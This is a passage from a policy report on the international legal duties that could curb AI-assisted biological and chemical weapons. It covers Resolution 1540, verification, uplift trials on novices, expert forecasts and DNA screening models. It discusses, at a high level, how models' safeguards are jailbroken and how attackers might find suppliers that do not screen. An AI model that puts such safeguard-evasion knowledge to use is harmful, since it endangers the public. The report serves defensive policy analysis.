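President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction in September 2003. Early in 2004, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad, which made the danger from private networks hard to dismiss. The permanent members spent months agreeing on a draft before they showed it to the ten elected members. The Council adopted the resolution about seven months after Bush's request.

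The sponsors won the remaining votes partly by leaving things out of the resolution. The drafters removed language on intercepting suspicious shipments after China objected. The resolution does not authorise force, and it lets each state choose its own laws. One paragraph protects states' existing rights and duties under the main weapons treaties. The committee that monitors implementation had an initial term of only two years and no power to punish anyone. The duties also concern non-State actors, so no permanent member had to give up any of its own weapons.

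Many governments still disliked how the resolution was made. States normally take on lasting legal duties by negotiating and ratifying a treaty, often with a vote in parliament. In the Council, fifteen governments made rules for every state, and five of them could veto any later change. India objected to outsiders prescribing laws that its parliament should decide. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, argued that such a small body should not legislate for the world. Some states also resented new duties imposed by nuclear-armed countries that were slow to disarm. Pakistan eventually voted in favour, after changes to the text and assurances that the resolution would not be used to justify force.

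Drafters could take the same approach to a duty on AI misuse by adding a sentence stating that nothing in the resolution requires a state to license, delay or forbid the publication of a general-purpose model. This would give China and the United States some of the protection that the treaty paragraph gave nuclear-armed states in 2004. The objection to the Council acting as a legislator would remain, and might be stronger now because developing countries worry that a few rich states will write the rules for AI without them.

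### What states have done with it since

Most governments have reported on their laws, but fewer have planned how to improve them. The UN's summary of a Council meeting in August 2025 records that 185 of the 193 member states had submitted a first report, and only 48 had put forward national priorities or plans for implementation. Twenty-four states had made 33 requests for help. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council, still counted 185 first reports in March 2026 and said that 157 states had named an official contact point.

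A first report shows only that a government has described its laws. The report could be many years old, and the laws may have little effect if nobody enforces them. The committee records national measures in a standard table called a matrix, and last revised the template in 2017. South Korea has asked whether the template still suits current technology. The template predates today's language models, so governments that want the committee to take AI into account could reasonably start with it.

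Disputes among the permanent members slow the committee. Its experts may accept an invitation or carry out a proposal only if no committee member objects. The United States told the Council in 2025 that Russia had kept the experts away from events, particularly those with Western sponsors or on sensitive topics such as the development of synthetic pathogens. It also accused China of blocking that year's programme of work over the effect of export controls on trade. China rejected the accusation. Russia said the committee must stay within its mandate and should not take on topics such as digital development and information security.

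Relations improved slightly in 2026. The committee agreed on a programme of work, although only six of its nine expert posts were filled in March. In a speech that month, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, MacNaughtan welcomed the agreement on Britain's behalf but said unwarranted objections still kept experts from some events. The committee must finish a comprehensive review by December 2027, and Britain wants it to produce clear recommendations.

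### Four legal forms

| Form | Who is bound | Who can block it | How others check | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Council resolution | Every UN member | Any permanent member | National reports, unless the Council adds more | Months if the five agree |
| Guidance under Resolution 1540 | Nobody, though the resolution itself still binds | Any of the committee's 15 members | National reports and the matrix | Possibly with the 2027 review |
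| Decision under the Biological Weapons Convention | Its parties, with disputed legal force | In practice, any party | Voluntary reviews and annual exchanges of information | Possibly at the conference due by the end of 2027 |
| Parallel national laws with conditions on market access | Companies that make or sell in those markets | No foreign government | Audits, certificates and test orders | About one to three years per law |

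A new Security Council resolution would reach furthest, but it needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto. It could require states to screen DNA orders and to punish people who knowingly supply weapons-adapted models. The American and Russian positions make this unlikely now, especially if the title mentions AI. A resolution limited to DNA synthesis and weapons crimes would be more likely to pass, because the Council has already claimed authority over both subjects. An attack could also bring quick agreement. The Council adopted its sweeping resolution on terrorist finance 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A text written that quickly might restrict far more than governments would accept today, which is a reason to have a narrower draft ready.

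Guidance would be weaker but would not require governments to accept new law. The committee produced its first voluntary technical guide to national export controls in 2025, which is a recent precedent for a guide to DNA screening. A screening guide could also have some indirect legal effect. The Australia Group's common lists already include some automated machines that make DNA, so paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540, on related materials, arguably covers them. If the guide persuaded more states to list such machines, the duty to control them would become harder to dispute.

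Russia could still block a guide, and its complaint about digital topics suggests it would object to a chapter on AI models. A guide covering only DNA suppliers and laboratory machines would be easier to defend as part of the committee's existing work, but even this might fail, given Russia's reported objections to events on synthetic pathogens.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could instead agree at their next review conference that Article IV, which requires them to prevent biological weapons work at home, includes a duty to screen. Under the law of treaties, later agreements between the parties help determine what a treaty means. Lawyers disagree about whether a conference's final document amounts to such an agreement, so the text would have to say plainly that it is meant as one. Every party could take part, which would answer the complaint about fifteen states legislating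 for the rest. But the conference works by consensus, so a single government could block the agreement. Iran or Russia might demand progress on a verification protocol in return for its consent.

The convention would not cover chemical suppliers, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could adopt a separate decision on them. The permanent members have no veto there, and if consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting can decide. China and Russia could lose such a vote, but a decision they had opposed would do little to improve checks by Chinese and Russian suppliers.

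Parallel national laws do not require consensus. The EU or the United States would require every DNA supplier that sells to customers there, including foreign suppliers, to meet a screening standard. A Chinese company that wanted to keep those customers would have to screen their orders even if China had no such law. If China later adopted its own law, the three markets could recognise one another's screening certificates.

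Another problem with this method is that a small country's suppliers would have to obey foreign laws that their government had no part in writing. World Trade Organization rules allow exceptions for security, but a law that treated foreign suppliers more harshly than domestic ones would invite a legal challenge. A supplier that sold only to unregulated customers could ignore the arrangement.

Market access rules give governments less control over open-weight models than over synthetic DNA. DNA has to reach the customer as a physical package, and customs officers can ask for a certificate. A developer can upload weights to a foreign site without selling anything in the country where people download them. Governments could require test reports from companies that sell cloud services based on an open model, which would give its developer a commercial reason to test. That rule would not cover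 people who download the model for private use.

Criminal law differs from the other duties because no company gains a market by supporting it. Each country would pass its own offence, and other countries would benefit when it shared evidence and prosecuted offenders. The permanent members could adopt matching offences without a joint text, although a Security Council resolution or a treaty would help in countries that have not yet made the conduct a crime.

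### How could states check one another?

A government can verify some promises by reading published laws. It can see whether a screening law covers privately funded buyers and whether a criminal offence covers people who supply adapted models. The 1540 Committee's matrix records roughly this information, but it can't show whether suppliers obey the law.

For DNA, test orders would provide better evidence. If a share *q* of a country's suppliers would wrongly ship a suspicious order, and inspectors send *n* orders to suppliers chosen at random from a large market, the chance of finding at least one failure is

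1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If one supplier in five would fail, ten orders would expose at least one failure about 89% of the time, and twenty would about 99% of the time.

One bad result would not prove that the country had broken its promise, because every large market will have some careless suppliers. An agreement should therefore judge a government by whether it then investigates, makes the supplier fix the fault, and passes a repeat test. Otherwise, a rival could use a single failure to accuse the whole country of helping terrorists.

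Foreign evaluators who repeat a developer's tests on an open model would have to agree on how much to retrain it, or two honest laboratories could reach different results. For closed models, each government would have to trust the other's evaluators or accept a summary.

Criminal duties are the hardest to check. A country that reports no prosecutions for weapons misuse might have nobody plotting it, or might not be investigating. Other states could look at whether the country answers requests for evidence, but they would be judging from very few cases.

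All these checks apply to companies and private individuals. They would not reveal a secret government weapons programme, and the United States and Russia could accept them without first settling their accusations about each other's laboratories. That makes agreement more realistic than it was for the 2001 protocol, which tried to verify what governments were doing.

The consequences of failing to meet a duty would depend on its legal form. Under market-access laws, an importing country could suspend a supplier's certificate within days. If the complaint went to the Security Council instead, a permanent member that had neglected its own duties could veto any action against it.

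## How much biological and chemical risk would remain if all these duties were in force?

Nobody can reliably estimate how much risk would remain. On plausible numbers, DNA screening would leave more than half of the biological risk, and the other duties would reduce the remainder by amounts that nobody has measured. Chemical checks would probably leave a larger share of the chemical risk. The duties would be most effective against an amateur who has to buy synthetic DNA, and least effective against a government, a trusted insider or someone who gets a pathogen from nature. How dangerous amateurs are depends on how much AI helps them, and the trials on that have had mixed results.

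### How much AI helps beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence comes from a trial with real laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Nobody taught the participants laboratory methods, and the staff judging the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

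Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled people's chances or cut them by three-quarters.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the group without it, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the team tracked. After seeing the results, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were least useful when participants needed exact materials, because they often recommended the wrong ones.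 Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates the team observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials supplied, so they never faced the step where DNA screening would apply. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

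Lack of laboratory skill stops most beginners, but five people finished the core tasks without AI after about eight weeks of part-time work.

The results are more relevant to open-weight models than the choice of closed models might suggest, because the models ran without safety classifiers, the separate screening programs that users of an open model can also leave off. Refusals trained into the models may still have held some participants back. The age of the tested models is a bigger problem. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, so by December 2026 anyone could download a model at least as capable overall as those in the trial. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a charity that helped pay for the trial, wrote in the Institute for Progress guide to DNA security that they would bet it was the last such study to find no clear effect.

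### What trials on a computer add

Early planning exercises also found little uplift. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes one by RAND in which 45 people worked in groups to plan a biological attack. The groups with a language model and the internet did not score significantly higher than those with the internet alone.

Newer models have produced a much larger effect on written and computing tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from 2025, and others had only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly threefold. The study's headline figure, that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds.

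Novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it on a test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, while experts without AI scored 31%. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so people who learn to use them well may gain more. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. However, only ten people took the written tests, nobody had to make anything work in a laboratory, and everyone knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their effort.

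Open models now have at least as much of this knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 13 open models scored between 48% and 61% on a July 2026 version of the same pathogen test, above the expert mark of 31%. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested without a human user averaged 41%. The two versions of the test may differ in difficulty, but only a large difference would explain the gap.

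Reflection AI, an American developer, also ran a small trial before releasing its open-weight model Beam in November 2026. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3, and an expert marked the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one person, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

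The trial can't support the company's conclusion that neither model gives a novice material help, because it had no group with only the internet. Comparing one open model with another also repeats the problem of the moving baseline, in which each release is used to justify the next. The scores of zero do suggest that most people without scientific training would make no progress in an afternoon. But a public safety official should worry less about the typical user than about the one who scored 56, and a trial with ten people per group can hardly measure how common such users are.

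There is less evidence on chemical weapons. Reflection AI relied mainly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry. The 13 models answered 59% to 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The company reported no chemistry trial with human participants, and none of the other trials described here covered chemistry.

### The case that tests understate the danger

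Many biologists think that making a pathogen takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by watching and doing rather than by reading. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in a RAND analysis, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb, and argue that words can convey most of what a determined person needs. They then questioned three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about a difficult stage in producing a live virus, and reported that all three gave accurate guidance.

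They studied what the models wrote but did not ask beginners to follow it. Hong and colleagues ran a test close to that with newer models, and about 95% of the people with AI failed to finish. But those participants were mostly students paid by the hour, who had to stop after eight weeks. Someone set on an attack could keep trying for a year. Both findings can be true if a model can describe the work correctly but most beginners still can't do it within two months.

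Uplift also depends on who the attacker is. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain mostly information and help with fixing mistakes, but still to be limited by their lack of skill and equipment. An organised group can do more with the same information because it can pool skills and share a laboratory. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but a small improvement to a capable programme could matter more than a large improvement to an amateur's. The laboratory trial tested only beginners working alone, so it leaves out people whom modest help might make dangerous.

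### What forecasters expect

Trials measure skill, but estimating how much added skill would raise the risk of an attack still takes judgment. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports such judgments from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

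| What the experts had to assume | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a certain live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

At 1.25% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 12%. The safeguards would cut the annual risk to 0.4% and the ten-year chance to about 4%, which would remove roughly nine-tenths of the increase that AI caused.

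That encouraging result does not apply to open-weight models. The study's key findings mention two safeguards: measures against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and a legal duty on DNA companies to screen customers and orders. But *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the study, adds further down that the experts also had to assume that frontier models had closed weights. The duties examined here leave open weights legal, so they would lack one of the conditions behind the 0.4% estimate. If the experts thought that each safeguard helped, their estimate for screening alone would be between 0.4% and 1.25%.

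The forecasts also depend on how people think about hypothetical events. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the annual risk should then have been 1.5%. Yet a second group's median forecast later that year was still 0.3%. The second group had different members and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Even so, people seem to have been less alarmed by a high test score once it had happened than when they were asked to imagine it.

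That second group also predicted the results of the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that 77 forecasters expected 27% of the people with AI to finish the core tasks, more than five times the true share. Virologists made the worst predictions. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made success five times as likely.

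The individual estimates behind these medians vary enormously. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more. The estimates also include laboratory accidents, which a duty aimed at weapons would barely affect.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar range by a different method, a simple model based on past attacks and expert judgement. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a complex virus and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Most years would have no such epidemic, so governments would find it hard to tell from experience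 whether their defences were working.

### An illustrative calculation for DNA screening

A simple formula shows why even a good screening law would leave substantial risk. Let *s* be the share of biological risk that passes through commercial DNA synthesis, *c* the share of suppliers that screen, and *d* the share of dangerous orders that those suppliers detect and stop. The share of risk that remains is

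*R* = 1 − *s* × *c* × *d*

With *s* = 0.6, *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.57. These inputs are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured *s*. The formula is useful because it shows which inputs matter.

| Situation | *s* | *c* | *d* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Only half of suppliers screen | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Fewer attackers need commercial DNA | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
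| Every supplier screens perfectly | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Buyers can identify suppliers that don't screen | 0.6 | near 0 | 0.9 | near 1 |

The fourth row sets a limit. However good screening becomes, it can't touch the risk that never passes through a DNA company.

The last row is the most worrying. The formula assumes that an attacker picks a supplier at random, and so has an 80% chance of reaching one that screens. If attackers can tell which suppliers don't screen, they will go to those. Coverage in the formula then falls towards zero, and nearly all the risk remains.

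The formula also assumes a single attempt. An attacker refused by one supplier may try another, which would raise *R* unless the first supplier's report reaches the police in time. Fear of being reported could lower *R* by deterring some people from ever placing an order.

The Institute for Progress guide emphasizes this deterrent effect and compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police trace stolen cars in the 1980s and 1990s. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. The comparison is less apt than it looks because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas a person planning an attack may need only one successful purchase.

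Existing evidence suggests a far worse starting point than the example. In the exercise described earlier, only 2 of 38 suppliers did not ship the hazardous genetic material that a fictitious organisation ordered. Using 2/38 in place of *c* × *d* gives an *R* of about 0.97. According to the Institute for Progress, experts fiercely disputed that study's methods, but several unpublished studies support its general conclusion.

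### What the 2030 targets count

The Institute for Progress guide sets four targets for 2030. More than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers should screen both orders and customers. 90% of suppliers should identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Attackers should find it hard to work out which suppliers would let an order through, and honest customers should still get DNA cheaply and quickly.

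The first two targets resemble *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.9, but both count companies rather than orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has estimated that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which promise to screen, hold about 80% of the world market. By market share, roughly one order in five goes unscreened and the industry has nearly reached the first target. Measured by companies, it is much further away, because many small suppliers don't belong to the consortium.

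For this purpose, counting companies is arguably better than measuring market share, which reflects where ordinary customers shop. An attacker can buy from the smallest company as easily as from the largest. But a count gives equal weight to suppliers that can make long, accurate genes and suppliers that can't. The second target has a similar weakness, since a company could recognise the hazardous sequences in a test and still ship them to a customer it failed to vet.

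Screening laws in China, the United States and the EU would not be enough to reach 80% coverage. The guide estimates that about 200 companies supply gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Even if every supplier in those places complied, coverage would be about 69%. The rest would have to come from other countries' laws or from companies that screen voluntarily.

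The targets rest on a more detailed model than the formula above, in which an attacker may give up beforehand, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get caught, or try again. In this model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, because a determined buyer can still find a supplier that doesn't screen. The benefit grows quickly only after coverage passes 50% or 60%, which is a strong argument for mandatory screening over slow voluntary growth. The guide says that nothing special happens at exactly 80%. It was written by staff of an organisation that funds DNA security, and it doesn't list the probabilities behind its curve, so the curve's general shape deserves more trust than any particular point on it.

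Technology could also lower *s* and *d* after governments pass their laws. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that new ways of assembling DNA mean that checks on gene-length orders alone are no longer enough, and that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless companies update them. They still expect screening to work if it covers shorter pieces and benchtop machines. Although they have campaigned for screening, they say they would give it lower priority if it stopped being robust.

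A duty can be worth having even if it leaves more than half of the risk. The Institute for Progress cites an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which found that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost, mostly by preventing pandemics. That ratio depends on guesses about how likely an attack is, but screening is cheap enough to pay for itself without stopping every attacker.

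### Risks that the duties would leave

The other duties cover some of what screening misses, but several kinds of risk fall outside nearly all of them. The table shows the protection each duty would offer if governments enforced it reasonably well.

| Source of risk | DNA screening | Chemical customer checks | Testing and reporting on models | Rules on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State weapons programmes | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none, as a state won't prosecute itself |
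| Insiders at legitimate laboratories | Some, if an order doesn't fit their work | Some, for the same reason | Little | Some, if colleagues report them |
| Pathogens from nature or existing collections | None | None | Indirect, through early warning | Some, if police learn of the plan |
| Toxins | Some, if the attacker orders the genes | Some, if the law lists the toxin | Indirect | Some |
| Common industrial chemicals | None | Little, as honest buyers look the same | Indirect | Some |
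| Models already released | Full protection still applies | Full protection still applies | None | Full protection still applies |
| Countries that don't comply | Only on trade with countries that do | Only on trade with countries that do | None for models published there | Little without foreign evidence |

State programmes are the largest gap, judged by what an attacker could achieve. A government can make its own DNA and chemicals, hire specialists and train or modify models in secret. The duties do not cover such programmes, which remain a matter for the weapons conventions.

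Insiders are a problem because most of the checks test whether a customer is legitimate, which an insider is. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a separate category of threat because they can get past verification, authorisation and monitoring. Laboratories can reduce this risk with measures such as background checks and rules that two people must be present for certain work, but none of the duties would require these measures.

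People who obtain a live pathogen don't need to order its genes. The Institute for Progress considers live pathogens about as important to secure as synthetic DNA, and Monrad and colleagues have started a programme on pathogen collections, contract laboratories and automated laboratories. A treaty could extend customer checks to all three fairly easily, because they too are businesses or institutions that supply something on request, but it couldn't do the same for pathogens in the wild.

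*R* is probably closer to 1 for chemical weapons, which have no comparable chokepoint. But the harm from any one chemical attack is more limited, because chemicals don't spread from person to person. A government that cares most about pandemic-scale catastrophes would reasonably put biology first, although a chemical attack may be more likely.

The duties are most effective in the row on released models. Testing, along with any data filtering it encourages, is the only duty that comes too late for models that are already public.

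### Vaccines, surveillance and protective equipment

Some defences work regardless of where a pathogen comes from. A mask that filters the air protects its wearer whether the source is a state laboratory, an insider, a wild animal or an amateur with an open model. These defences apply to every biological row of the table, including those where the duties provide no protection.

Better preparation would also reduce the harm from epidemics that the duties fail to prevent, including those that screening can't stop because no DNA company is involved. If screening left 57% of the chance of an epidemic and preparation halved the deaths when one occurred, expected deaths would fall to about 28% of their original level.

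Some people conclude, with good reason, that preparation matters more once weights are public. Nobody can fix every copy of an open model after discovering a danger, so the response has to come from elsewhere. The expert forecast of 0.4% relied partly on closed weights, and a country that keeps weights open needs a substitute for that protection. Preparation is one of the few substitutes that don't depend on what happens to the model.

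The main objection to relying on vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment is that they are slow. The Institute for Progress accepts that they are the long-term answer, but expects them to take years to develop and deploy, even with AI speeding up the research. Covid vaccines reached people faster than any before them, yet low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Regulators have to approve a vaccine, factories have to make it and people have to agree to take it. If an attack came soon, the institute expects that governments would fall back on lockdowns while they waited. It therefore presents DNA screening as a stopgap until the other defences are ready.

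Open models could shorten part of the wait for vaccines and treatments. Chan and colleagues note that during the Covid pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Defenders can download open models even in countries that can't afford closed ones. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and a better vaccine design does little to help factories and clinics get doses to billions of people.

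The three kinds of preparation differ in how soon they would help. Scientists can't make a vaccine for a new pathogen until they have identified it, though governments can build the factories in advance. Surveillance, which means regularly testing patients, wastewater or travellers for unusual infections, lets the response start earlier. If the number of infections doubled every five days, a warning 15 days sooner would reach health officials when there were one-eighth as many cases to trace. Protective equipment already in storage can help without any warning, because hospital staff can use a good respirator before anyone knows what they are facing.

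Vaccines and wastewater tests are no use in a chemical attack, where victims fall ill within minutes or hours. Detectors, protective suits for rescue workers and stocks of antidotes can save lives, but only if they are close to the attack, and placing them throughout a large country is expensive.

Preparation has a political advantage over every duty in the table. A government can pay for it without agreement from China or America, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto it. It would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. Poor countries, however, would need others to pay, and an outbreak that starts where surveillance is weakest would have the most time to spread. A government that wants to keep publishing open models could reasonably begin with respirators and surveillance, at home and abroad, since both can be in place years before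 a vaccine against an unknown pathogen.
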